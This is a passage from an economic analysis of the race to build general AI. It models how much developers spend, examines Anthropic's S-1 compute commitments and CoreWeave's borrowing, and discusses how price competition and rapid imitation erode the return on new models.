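Developers also choose how much to spend, as well as when. In a simple model of this, each developer's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. If a developer spends x, all developers together spend S, and the prize is worth P today, its expected gain is

(x / S) × P − x

If a developer spends x and all developers together spend S, an extra dollar raises its chance of winning by (S − x) / S². It should keep spending until that increase times the prize, P, equals one dollar. With n equal developers, S is nx, and each spends (n − 1)/n² of the prize. The table shows this spending for a prize of $1 trillion.

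| Rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Each expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250 billion | $500 billion | $250 billion |
| 3 | $222 billion | $667 billion | $111 billion |
| 5 | $160 billion | $800 billion | $40 billion |
| 10 | $90 billion | $900 billion | $10 billion |

With five rivals, total spending on the race equals 80% of the prize's value. Each investor still has a positive expected return, but four out of five lose everything they put in.

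Each developer's spending and expected gain are proportional to the prize, so an arrival date three years away instead of ten raises both by the same factor of 2.7 as before. But if the closer date also increases the number of serious rivals from three to five, each developer's expected gain falls by a factor of 2.8, which roughly cancels the increase. Short timelines could therefore lead to far more spending on AI without making any single developer a better investment.

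### If second place also pays

In this contest, one developer gets everything. Suppose instead that the winner gets $600 billion and each of the four losers gets $100 billion. The rivals then compete only for the $500 billion difference, so each spends $80 billion instead of $160 billion and expects to gain $120 billion instead of $40 billion.

Today's market looks more like this second case. No paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* (2026). When Anthropic's models lost ground to rivals in the third quarter of 2026, its quarterly revenue growth slowed from 145% to 45%, which hurt the company but far less than losing the whole market would have. Waiting still seems expensive, even when no one can win outright. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue that quarter came from models less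 than six months old, so a developer that stopped investing for a year would probably lose most of its sales.

Cheap imitation also makes racing less attractive. Open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months on average, according to the research institute Epoch AI. A follower that can copy most of the leader's work saves more by waiting. As the first table shows, if waiting cuts costs by 60% instead of 30%, the acceptable risk of losing the prize rises from 21% to 45%. The leader also has less time to profit from its spending.

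The model also assumes that every developer's dollar is equally effective. Suppose instead that two rivals are competing for a $1 trillion prize and the leader's dollars are twice as effective, perhaps because it has better AI researchers, human or artificial. Each then spends $222 billion. The leader expects to gain $444 billion and the follower $111 billion, compared with $250 billion each in an even race. If the leader's dollars are ten times as effective, each spends only $83 billion and the follower expects to gain about $8 billion. A large head start therefore makes the race cheaper but leaves the follower barely worth funding.

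Uncertainty about demand can also slow the race. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* models two firms adding capacity in a market that grows unpredictably. If demand is volatile enough, both wait and invest together at the date that is best for society. Demand for AI is hard to predict too, but the firms in that model compete for ordinary sales. A developer that expects the first general AI to be worth trillions has a stronger reason to invest early.

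### The risk of spending too little

Some executives have said that under-investing is a greater danger than over-investing. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said on the Access podcast in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that investing too little was the higher risk. He argued that a company that prepared for superintelligence in five years would be unprepared if it came in three. In November 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on X that having too little computing power was a more serious and more likely risk for his company than having too much.

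Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put more weight on the opposite error. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that if Anthropic bought enough compute for $1 trillion of revenue and earned $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. (Since late 2025, Anthropic has nonetheless promised to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers.)

The difference partly reflects what each company could do with surplus computing power. Meta could use it for its advertising business, while Anthropic has no comparable business. Zuckerberg also has existing profits to protect, but his argument still holds only if the prize is very large. In the five-way contest, a developer that raised its spending from $160 billion to $360 billion would increase its chance of winning from 20% to 36%. With a $1 trillion prize, that increase would be worth $160 billion, less than the $200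 billion it would cost.

A company whose main business would collapse if a rival built general AI has a reason to invest even when it expects to lose money. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the conditions that lead to such investment the "suicide region". In its model, even the risk of a global catastrophe doesn't discourage companies from racing. The harm is the same for the leader and the follower, so it doesn't affect which of them a company would rather be. A developer that expects someone else to build the dangerous system anyway therefore gains nothing by holding back. The result would be weaker if a developer's own spending made the catastrophe more likely.

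The defensive motive to invest is strongest for large technology companies, which also supply much of the money. Most outside investors, such as pension funds, have no competing business to lose if they decline to invest in OpenAI and it succeeds, though their other shares may suffer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that large technology companies may be spending because falling behind would be catastrophic, not because they have concluded that transformative AI is near. It also warns that the biggest spenders often make the boldest claims about timelines, so their spending doesn't independently confirm their forecasts. Executives who are raising money also have a reason to warn against spending too little.

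### Slowing down alone

Anthropic made a stronger version of the argument in its S-1. In Zvi Mowshowitz's paraphrase (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026), the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Companies list anything that might go wrong in an S-1, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but the claim is consistent with METR's finding that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research. If one developer improves its models twice as fast as its rivals, its lead grows each year by the amount the rivals improve in a year, and a rival that waits falls further behind than it would have in the past.

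CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges two dangers in the filing: models that help to build their successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", and new models could arrive too fast for the company to evaluate them properly. Anthropic also says that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors that don't adopt them. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

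The contest model gives a rough estimate of what a developer would lose by spending less. If one of the five developers halves its spending to $80 billion, its chance of winning falls from 20% to 11%, but its expected gain falls only from $40 billion to $31 billion, and its investors would earn more per dollar. The loss is much larger if a lead compounds, since a developer that slows down might never catch up.

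If all five halve their spending, each one's expected gain triples to $120 billion. But any one of them could then raise its expected gain to $189 billion by spending $246 billion while the others held back, so the agreement would need enforcement. Anthropic's public position reflects the same problem. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company supports a pause in AI development only if several well-resourced labs in multiple countries agree to stop under the same conditions. An index fund that owns shares in all the rivals should favor such an agreement even more than the developers do, because it collects the prize whoever wins and pays for everyone's spending.

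## Computing capacity bought years before the revenue is known

A developer in the contest model picks its spending and then learns whether it has won. Real developers have to order most of their compute a year or more before they can use it, under contracts that run for years, so they commit to the spending before they know whether their revenue will cover it. A developer that believes in short timelines will forecast more revenue and order more compute, and it will still owe the money if the revenue comes late.

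### Why developers order early

Amodei told Patel that it takes a year or two to build or reserve a data centre. Consistent with that, Anthropic links its recent rise in revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). It has also reserved $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity that it expects to become available between 2028 and 2031, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), which relays a report by Fortune.

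Besides chips, a data centre needs a building, a grid connection and often new power plants, and a shortage of any one of these can leave the rest idle. Anthropic lists permits, legal challenges and supply-chain disruptions among the things that could delay its power connections. In June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to explain or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Goldman Sachs estimates that moratoriums on new data centres could affect 45% of planned US capacity, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%* (2026).

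A developer that waits for proof of customer demand before ordering computing capacity may find that rivals have taken what was available. Ordering too little can also lose sales. Anthropic says that customer demand has consistently exceeded its compute, so it has probably lost some.

### Being wrong by a year

Patel asked Amodei why he didn't buy far more computing capacity, given that he expected what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" perhaps within one to three years, and that such AI would be worth trillions of dollars a year. Amodei answered that he was fairly sure about the technology but much less sure how quickly it would bring in revenue. He thought the trillions might come one or two years after the AI, or conceivably five.

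He said that Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold each year. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Buying enough compute for that growth would mean committing to spend about $1 trillion a year for five years, or $5 trillion in total.

His best-known example, in which revenue reaches $800 billion instead of $1 trillion, is probably the weakest, because investors might cover a $200 billion gap for a company with sales that large. The argument is much stronger if revenue grows fivefold instead of tenfold, which leaves revenue of $250 billion and a gap of $750 billion. If the tenfold growth comes a year late, revenue is $100 billion and the gap is $900 billion, more than venture investors put into all companies worldwide in the first nine months of 2026.

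Patel objected that the capacity would never sit idle. The AI geniuses could start their own companies or do AI research, and a rival that bought $1 trillion of compute would gain an advantage. Amodei replied that the returns to research spending diminish, and that a company bankrupted by its orders can't use its lead. Patel's objection is strongest if AI can quickly improve itself, because spare compute would then be very valuable. Even then, the company would need money from customers or investors to pay this year's bill.

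Suppose a developer has revenue of $60 billion and expects it to triple every year. It contracts to buy $270 billion of compute in year two, half of the $540 billion it expects to earn that year. If growth starts a year late, revenue in year two is $180 billion, and the developer is $90 billion short before paying any staff. If growth starts two years late and the contract stays at $270 billion a year, the developer is $210 billion short in year two and another $90 billion short in year three.

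A more cautious developer might contract for $120 billion instead. Suppose, as in one of Amodei's examples, that each dollar of compute used to serve customers supports $3 of revenue, and that either developer can use up to two thirds of its compute that way. The table shows what each has left in year two after paying for compute.

| Compute ordered for year two | Growth on time (customers want $540 billion) | Growth a year late (customers want $180 billion) |
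|---|---|---|
| $270 billion | +$270 billion | −$90 billion |
| $120 billion | +$120 billion | +$60 billion |

The larger order comes out $150 billion ahead of the smaller one if growth is on time and $150 billion behind if growth is late. An investor who cares only about the average result should prefer the larger order if she thinks growth is more likely to be on time than late. The developer has an extra reason for caution, because late growth would force it to raise $90 billion just when it had missed its forecast.

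Amodei also thinks that, because a developer chooses its compute before it learns its demand, it makes a profit when it has underestimated demand and a loss when it has overestimated it. Anthropic's 2026 results fit this fairly well. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter as revenue more than doubled, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. In the third quarter, growth slowed, compute costs rose to 58% of revenue, and the operating margin fell to −3%, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

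### What Anthropic has promised to pay

According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, Anthropic has firm commitments of at least $417 billion, equal to nearly 13 years of revenue at its pace in the first half of 2026. Including cancellable contracts and planned deals nearly doubles the total. Reuters saw an earlier, confidential draft of the S-1 that listed the main contracts, and its report appears in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026).

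| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic get out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2 billion | Not given | Only in a default |
| Google | $111.1 billion | July 2033 | No, it must pay for any shortfall in use |
| Amazon | $110 billion | April 2036 | No, on similar terms |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | May 2033 | Only if Microsoft commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
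| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | 2029 | Mostly, with 90 days' notice |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | Not given | Not given |

The first four of the six contracts add up to about $414 billion of the $518 billion in the draft, which explains Anthropic's statement that about 80% of the total is non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. The xAI contract is closer to an option, because Anthropic can drop most of it if demand disappoints. By October, the contract had grown to as much as $120.5 billion under agreements with xAI's parent company, SpaceX.

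Anthropic reported larger totals as it amended its filing. The table of contractual obligations was blank until Anthropic filled it in on 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026).

| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Firm agreements since late 2025 | Yeni Şafak |
| $518 billion | Six partners over a decade, about 80% of it firm | CNA |
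| $542 billion to $567 billion | The $417 billion plus capacity reserved for 2028 to 2031 | UA.News |
| About $800 billion | Press estimates that add up contracts with different terms, some of them only potential spending | Tom's Hardware, IBTimes UK |
| $895.4 billion | Leases and purchase commitments in the 2 November amendment | National Law Review |
| $900.9 billion | Leases and purchase commitments in the 10 November amendment | Observer |

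The $900.9 billion figure includes lease payments that run to 2045, and probably deals Anthropic signed from around the end of September for data centres that partners will run for it, so its gap with the $417 billion figure doesn't mean that Anthropic doubled its orders in two weeks. The larger figure leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may owe under contracts without fixed amounts, which would bring the total to roughly $1.05 trillion to $1.08 trillion.

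The bill for the next year is a better guide than any of these totals to whether Anthropic could run out of money soon. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, about 8% of the $900.9 billion. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. If revenue stayed at that level and other costs stayed at 45% of revenue, Anthropic would lose roughly $34 billion over the year. It could cover that from the $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and credit lines it had at the end of September, even without the proceeds of its stock market listing.

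If revenue grew by about 25% a quarter, the bill would stay at around 58% of revenue, though capacity from cancellable contracts may add to the bill. Third-quarter growth was still well above 25%, so a further slowdown alone wouldn't cause a crisis in the first year. The danger increases as more capacity arrives. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered, about one and a half times the company's annualized third-quarter revenue.

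Anthropic could also lose revenue much more easily than it could cut costs. Usage-based sales, where customers pay for what they use, made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The customers in Anthropic's retention measure were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, but under this pricing they can spend less the next month. At least two thirds of the compute goes to training, research and internal use, so Anthropic could shift it to customers if demand surged. If demand fell, cutting research would save little money because Anthropic would still have to pay for most of its compute contracts.

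OpenAI may already have a mild version of this problem. It has committed to about $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade, but its annualised revenue was $50 billion in November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its own outlook, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Reuters could not verify the report, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. Spread evenly over 2027 to 2030, the commitments would cost almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times that revenue. OpenAI says it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of the third quarter, so it has time for growth to resume. The reports attribute the weak revenue to a poorly received model, though falling prices can leave a developer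 with the same gap.

### Why lenders gain little from AGI

A developer whose revenue falls short can try to sell shares or borrow. A strong belief in AGI makes selling shares easier but helps much less with borrowing. Suppose a company owes $100 billion, and an investor thinks it will end up worth $2 trillion, $200 billion or $20 billion. If she becomes convinced that AGI is near, she will think the best outcome is more likely, and the worst one slightly more likely because a rival may win.

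| The company ends up worth | Lenders get | Shareholders get | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | $100 billion | $1.9 trillion | 5% | 20% |
| $200 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion | 75% | 55% |
| $20 billion | $20 billion | Nothing | 20% | 25% |

Her new belief raises the average payoff to shareholders from $170 billion to $435 billion but lowers the average payoff to lenders from $84 billion to $80 billion. To get back $100 billion on average, lenders would have to charge enough interest to be owed about $127 billion instead of $120 billion. If she thought AGI made failure less likely, the loan would be worth somewhat more to her.

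Even when developers borrow little, their plans depend partly on lenders, who finance many of the data centres that developers rent but would gain little from AGI. Goldman Sachs puts debt issued by the largest cloud companies at $296 billion in 2026 and expects $440 billion in 2027.

### CoreWeave's borrowing costs

CoreWeave, whose customers include OpenAI, had about $50 billion of debt in October 2026, according to KSL's *Private credit roundup*. The research firm CreditSights expected it to burn around $80 billion of cash over the next three and a half years, according to Mint's *The riskiest corner of the AI trade is crashing into higher rates*. In mid-October, insuring $100 of CoreWeave's debt against default cost about $12 a year. Assuming lenders recover 40% of their money after a default, that price implies a default chance of about 20% a year, or 63% over five years. The true chance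 is probably lower, since sellers of this insurance also charge for taking the risk. By 25 November the price implied a chance above 70%, and one of CoreWeave's bonds yielded 18%, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave’s banks to sell US$4.5 billion Meta-tied loan next week*.

CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue rose 168% to $3.66 billion, and it had orders worth $132.5 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *CoreWeave’s Bonds Signal Cooling Investor Angst On Elevated Debt Load*. But it lost $709 million in the quarter. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said the company would not borrow without collateral "at current yields" and would rely more on customers paying in advance.

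Lenders were still willing to lend to CoreWeave if a creditworthy customer's payments would cover the debt, so they were evidently more worried about who would pay than about whether anyone would use the chips. Around the end of November, CoreWeave began selling a six-year loan through a separate entity that pledged AI chips as collateral. Meta had contracted to use those chips, and its payments would cover the interest and principal, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave kicks off sale of US$4.3 billion loan tied to Meta*. Investors placed more than $10 billion of orders for the $4.35 billion loan, which pushed the rate down to 3 percentage points above the benchmark, according to UDN's *需求強！CoreWeave籌43.5億美元、認購金額破百億 成功壓低借款成本*. Early discussions had put the loan's yield at 7% to 7.5%, while one of CoreWeave's ordinary bonds yielded about 16.7%.

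CoreWeave's troubles are only a rough guide to what lenders think about AGI. The October sell-off came after inflation data suggested that interest rates would stay high, which hurts any company that depends on debt. CoreWeave's shares also fell by as much as 28% that week, so shareholders were nervous too. Lenders who buy after a fall can also make large gains. Someone who paid the late-November low of 71.75 cents on the dollar for the bonds due in 2032 would gain 39% plus interest if CoreWeave repaid in full.

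### Chips that lose value

Chips lose value as newer ones come out, and companies record the loss as depreciation. Chips bought for $60 billion cost a company $10 billion a year if it uses them for six years, or $20 billion a year if they are obsolete after three.

Long contracts can pass this risk to the developer. If the price of the same computing capacity falls by 30% a year, as in the earlier waiting example, a developer that locks in today's price for five years will pay about four times what a new customer pays in the fifth year. Over the whole contract, it will pay 80% more than if it had rented year by year. If capacity is scarce, though, rents may not fall at all, and the developer benefits from having the contract.

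Short timelines make the resale value of chips harder to predict. AI that helps design chips could make today's chips obsolete sooner, but AI that can do a skilled person's work would make any chip that runs it more valuable, even an old one. In the autumn of 2026 there was more evidence of scarcity than of obsolescence, since chip prices were rising and Anthropic said that it couldn't meet demand. Lenders still have to worry about disappointing demand for AI, because that is when borrowers are most likely to default and when used chips would sell for the least. A loan repaid gradually, like the one tied to Meta, reduces this risk.

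Google's TPU chips may be harder to rent out again than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them, according to an analyst at the credit rating agency KBRA. Broadcom, which produces TPUs, has therefore given a guarantee to the lenders behind a $63 billion deal to lease equipment to Anthropic, as UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) reports. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the remaining debt, Broadcom will pay the difference. For example, if $100 is outstanding and the equipment sells for $40, Broadcom pays $32.50 and the lenders lose $27.50. Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion.

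### When suppliers are also investors

Broadcom's guarantee is one of several ways that suppliers help developers pay them. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, has an option to invest another $20 billion, and has agreed to lend or otherwise provide up to $15 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity, according to Mint's *Explained*. The option and the milestone funding total up to $35 billion of new money, nearly a third of the $110 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. AMD has agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and expects to supply it with more than $20 billion of capacity.

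In the most complex of these arrangements, Anthropic can pay Broadcom up to $42 billion of its lease bills with convertible notes, a form of debt that can become shares. The notes normally carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and the notes can convert at 85% of the market price, so $1 billion of notes would become about $1.18 billion of shares. Anthropic's other shareholders would bear that cost when revenue was already lower than expected.

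Circular financing is not necessarily a sign of weak demand. Suppliers lend to customers in many industries, and Anthropic had $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. It becomes dangerous if too little money comes in from outside the circle. The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?* reports that Gartner, a research firm, expects data centre operators to need $8.5 trillion to cover their costs through 2030, while businesses and consumers spend only $3.6 trillion on AI. If Gartner is right, suppliers' money can only postpone the losses. Such forecasts have a wide margin of error, but spending would have to be more than double the forecast to close the gap.

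The International Monetary Fund has warned of a "triple whammy" if AI proves less profitable than expected, Yeni Şafak reports: share prices would fall, debts would become harder to repay, and promised revenue would not arrive. Amazon could suffer all three through Anthropic, since it owns shares in the company, has agreed to finance it and is counting on Anthropic to spend $110 billion. Nvidia is similarly exposed to CoreWeave because it owns shares in the company, is its main chip supplier and has agreed to buy its unsold capacity until April 2032. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, noted that suppliers' guarantees may make individual loans safer while concentrating risk in the financial system. Broadcom's guarantee, for example, reduces a lender's risk from a default by Anthropic but increases its exposure to anything that would hurt both companies at the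 same time.

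## How price competition and imitation cut the return on a new model

A developer can pay for its computing contracts only if it can charge enough for its models, which depends on how much better they are than the alternatives. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow", TechCentral.ie reports. If that happens, Anthropic's sales could keep growing while the profit on them disappears.

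### Why identical products sell at running cost

Suppose two developers have each spent $10 billion on a model, and customers can't tell the models apart. Serving a million tokens costs either developer $1. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and developers usually charge per million.) If both charge $2, they split the market and earn $1 on every million tokens. If one cuts its price to $1.90, it takes all the customers and its profit rises by 80%. The other then does better by charging $1.80, and the undercutting continues until the price is close to $1. At that price, each developer recovers almost none of its $10 billion.

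The research bill doesn't stop the price from falling, because both developers have already paid it. Serving one more customer costs $1, so either developer would rather sell at any price above that than lose the sale. Economists call this kind of price competition Bertrand competition.

The compute contracts described in the previous section could push the price even lower. A developer that has to pay for chips whether or not it uses them spends almost nothing extra to serve another customer on idle ones. Unless it has valuable research to run on those chips, it gains from selling at nearly any price.

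A developer with lower running costs than its rivals can still make money. If it can serve a million tokens for 60 cents while its rivals spend $1, it can charge just under $1 and keep almost 40 cents.

Several analysts think AI is heading for this kind of competition. In *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, Dubach (2026) quotes the venture investor David Cahn, who says that without a monopoly or oligopoly, businesses with high fixed costs and low running costs "almost always see prices competed down to marginal cost, like airlines". The world's airlines made a total net profit of $36 billion between 1945 and 2000, or 0.8% of their revenue. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) described fierce competition among the leading AI developers and attributed it to the technology itself.

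Investors would have no reason to fund another model if they expected competition to hold its price down to its running cost from the start. Those who do invest are counting on a period before rivals catch up when the developer can charge more than the model costs to run.

### How long a lead has to last

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model costs $10 billion to develop and brings in $30 billion a year at a 50% gross margin. It earns $1.25 billion of gross profit a month and recovers its development cost in eight months.

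Now suppose rivals match the model after four months and its price halves, while usage and the cost of serving each customer stay the same. By then the model has earned $5 billion after serving costs. From that point its revenue of $1.25 billion a month only covers the cost of running it, so it never earns the other $5 billion.

If a model brings in R a month at a gross margin of m, and its price falls by a fraction d, its monthly gross profit becomes R × (m − d). A price cut as large as the gross margin eliminates the gross profit. More usage doesn't help then, because the developer earns nothing on each extra token.

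| Gross margin at launch | What happens after four months | Time to repay $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nothing, because the lead lasts | 8 months |
| 50% | Price halves | Never |
| 50% | Price halves and usage triples | Never |
| 50% | Price and unit cost halve | 12 months |
| 50% | Price and unit cost halve, and usage doubles | 8 months |
| 85% | Price halves | Just under 6 months |

The last row uses Anthropic's margin. Tom's Hardware estimates from the S-1 that the company kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier. At that margin, a developer could halve its price and still recover the cost of the model fairly quickly.

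But the 85% leaves out the cost of making the models. This is normal for a software company, which can sell a product for years after writing it. Over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old, so OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1: Finance Takeaways* (2026) asks how much of the research budget is really a running cost. If half of it were, the gross margin for the first half of the year would be 55.5%. (OnlyCFO chose the half arbitrarily, to show how sensitive the margin is.)

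That calculation implies that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on research and development in six months. This was roughly nine tenths of the $10.8 billion or so in revenue it had left after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. If its average price had been 10% lower, with the same usage, it would have lost money even before paying for administration.

### What has happened to prices

Two estimates imply that the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen by about 85% a year. The investment research company Morningstar estimates that, for a fixed quantity of text and a fixed standard of model, the price fell 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026, TechCentral.ie reports. Dubach reports that for models that match the original GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions, the price per million input tokens fell from $30 in early 2023 to less than 10 cents three years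 later.

Epoch AI found a faster decline in 2025. For equal performance, the median price fell 50-fold a year, with a range from 9-fold to 900-fold depending on the task. These estimates vary too widely to put much weight on any single rate.

All of these series hold performance fixed, so they show how quickly an old model loses value. A developer can still charge a lot for a new one. In mid-July 2026, the list price for a million output tokens ranged from $4.25 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to $50 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, costs twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, so prices have risen at the top of the market while falling below it.

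Developers have also cut prices on their main products. OpenAI reduced the price of one of its flagship models by a factor of five in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September.

The price of a finished task can fall faster than the price of a token. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 completes a task for about 40% less than Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 costs about 25% less than Fable 5 on typical workloads. It attributes the savings to lower prices and better efficiency, achieved "while preserving our margins". If the 20% cut in token prices accounts for part of the Opus saving, Opus 5.5 must also use about a quarter fewer tokens per task. Such a cut is much less worrying for investors than one forced by a rival, because the developer's costs fall along with its price.

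### How quickly rivals and customers move

Epoch AI measured an average lag of about four months for open models, the same as the lead in the payback example. The example's price is also plausible, since Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5.

Rival models may be less close substitutes than their short lag on benchmarks suggests. In Dubach's most striking comparison, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 matches Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some benchmarks at 3% of the price, but Alibaba ran those evaluations itself. Customers also want reliability on long, messy jobs, which benchmarks measure poorly.

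Some of the best public evidence on whether customers switch models comes from Vercel, whose AI Gateway gives software teams access to hundreds of models through a single connection. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that among thousands of teams that used the service heavily in both June and July 2026, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models, and three in five changed at least a quarter. Switching takes a one-line change in a program. Earlier in the year, Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* found that teams also showed no loyalty to particular makers of open models.

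Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for three weeks because of an export-control suspension and came back on 1 July. In Vercel's data, its daily volume soon returned almost exactly to the old level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had never used it before. Many of the earlier users had presumably settled on other models, although rapid growth in the number of teams could explain part of the high share of new users.

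Customers leave old models quickly too. In August, most tokens on the gateway went to models less than four months old, according to TechRadar's *AI models are becoming outdated at record speed*. In Vercel's November data, a typical model peaked within four weeks of launch and had a half-life of about six weeks, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*. If usage halves every six weeks after the peak, a model's remaining sales equal less than nine weeks of sales at the peak rate. In the payback example, the model would earn back at most $3.7 billion of its $10 billion cost.

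A developer can survive a lower return on one model if customers move to its own next model. According to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, nine in ten teams that had been using Fable 5 on the gateway cut back in August, and more of them moved to Claude Opus 5, at roughly half the price per token, than to any other model. Anthropic kept many of these customers, but it earned less from each token and had to pay for a second model to keep them.

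Vercel counts all spending at list prices, which leaves out the discounts that large customers negotiate. Its customers chose a service designed to make switching easy, so they probably switch more than most businesses do.

### The DeepSeek scare

Investors had worried about cheap imitation nearly two years earlier. In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as one of OpenAI's best at a much lower price. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion. Investors feared that developers would need fewer chips if a small company could get this far with modest resources, and that they would have trouble charging enough to pay for the chips they had already ordered.

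The investors who sold were right that prices would fall. The 97% price decline that Morningstar reports covers almost exactly the period since the release. Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business* reports that in mid-2025 the analyst Mary Meeker's firm, Bond Capital, wrote that the economics of general-purpose models "look like commodity businesses with venture-scale burn".

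But spending on AI kept rising. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from nearly $1 billion in December 2024, before the release, to $3 billion at the end of May 2025. OpenAI raised $110 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $840 billion, and the largest technology companies kept increasing their capital spending.

DeepSeek was slow to gain much traffic on Vercel's gateway. It had less than 1% of the tokens in April 2026 and a quarter of them by July, when its cheapest model alone handled more tokens than all of Google's models combined. But almost none of the spending that Google lost went to DeepSeek.

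Investors reacted to a different kind of competition in the autumn of 2026. Shareholders were suggesting a valuation of $2 trillion for Anthropic in mid-August, but expectations fell to around $1.5 trillion after its quarterly growth slowed. To explain the slowdown, Mowshowitz mentions business lost to rivals' models, customers' concerns about data retention for Fable, and a possible seasonal effect. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and other products is nearing saturation. The cause matters to investors because a better model would win back customers from rivals but might not help much in a saturated market.

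### Whether growing usage makes up for falling prices

The usual reply to the price argument is that people use far more AI when it gets cheaper. A 90% price cut would not reduce total spending on AI as long as usage keeps growing at its current pace, according to Malik Ahmed Khan, a Morningstar equity analyst cited by TechCentral.ie. Usage would have to grow tenfold to make up for such a cut. Volume on Vercel's gateway doubled between May and July, and at that rate would grow tenfold in about seven months. Amazon's cloud business served more tokens in the first quarter of 2026 than in its entire previous history, according to Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026).

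This argument holds better for revenue than for profit. Anthropic spends about 15 cents serving customers for every dollar it earns. If it cut its price by 90% without lowering its costs, it would collect 10 cents for work that cost 15, and more usage would increase the loss. OpenAI had a milder version of this problem in 2025, when the cost of running its models quadrupled to $8.4 billion and its adjusted gross margin fell from 40% to 33%, according to Dubach.

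It is also hard to tell how much of the growth in usage is a response to lower prices. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in usage that follows a 1% fall in price. Spending rises after a price cut only if the elasticity is above one. In July the average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell by 13.6%, while volume grew by 59% and spending by 37%. The average price would hardly have moved if customers had kept June's mix of models, so these figures are not good evidence of a large elasticity. Customers probably used more tokens mainly for other reasons, such as new software agents that work on long tasks, and sent many of those tokens to cheap models.

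Tunguz, a venture investor, thinks data from the payments company Ramp show that buyers are price-elastic. A month after its launch, the expensive Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of Anthropic's tokens and 11% of spending on its models. This suggests that buyers avoid a premium when a cheaper model will do, but it doesn't show whether a lower price would have increased total spending.

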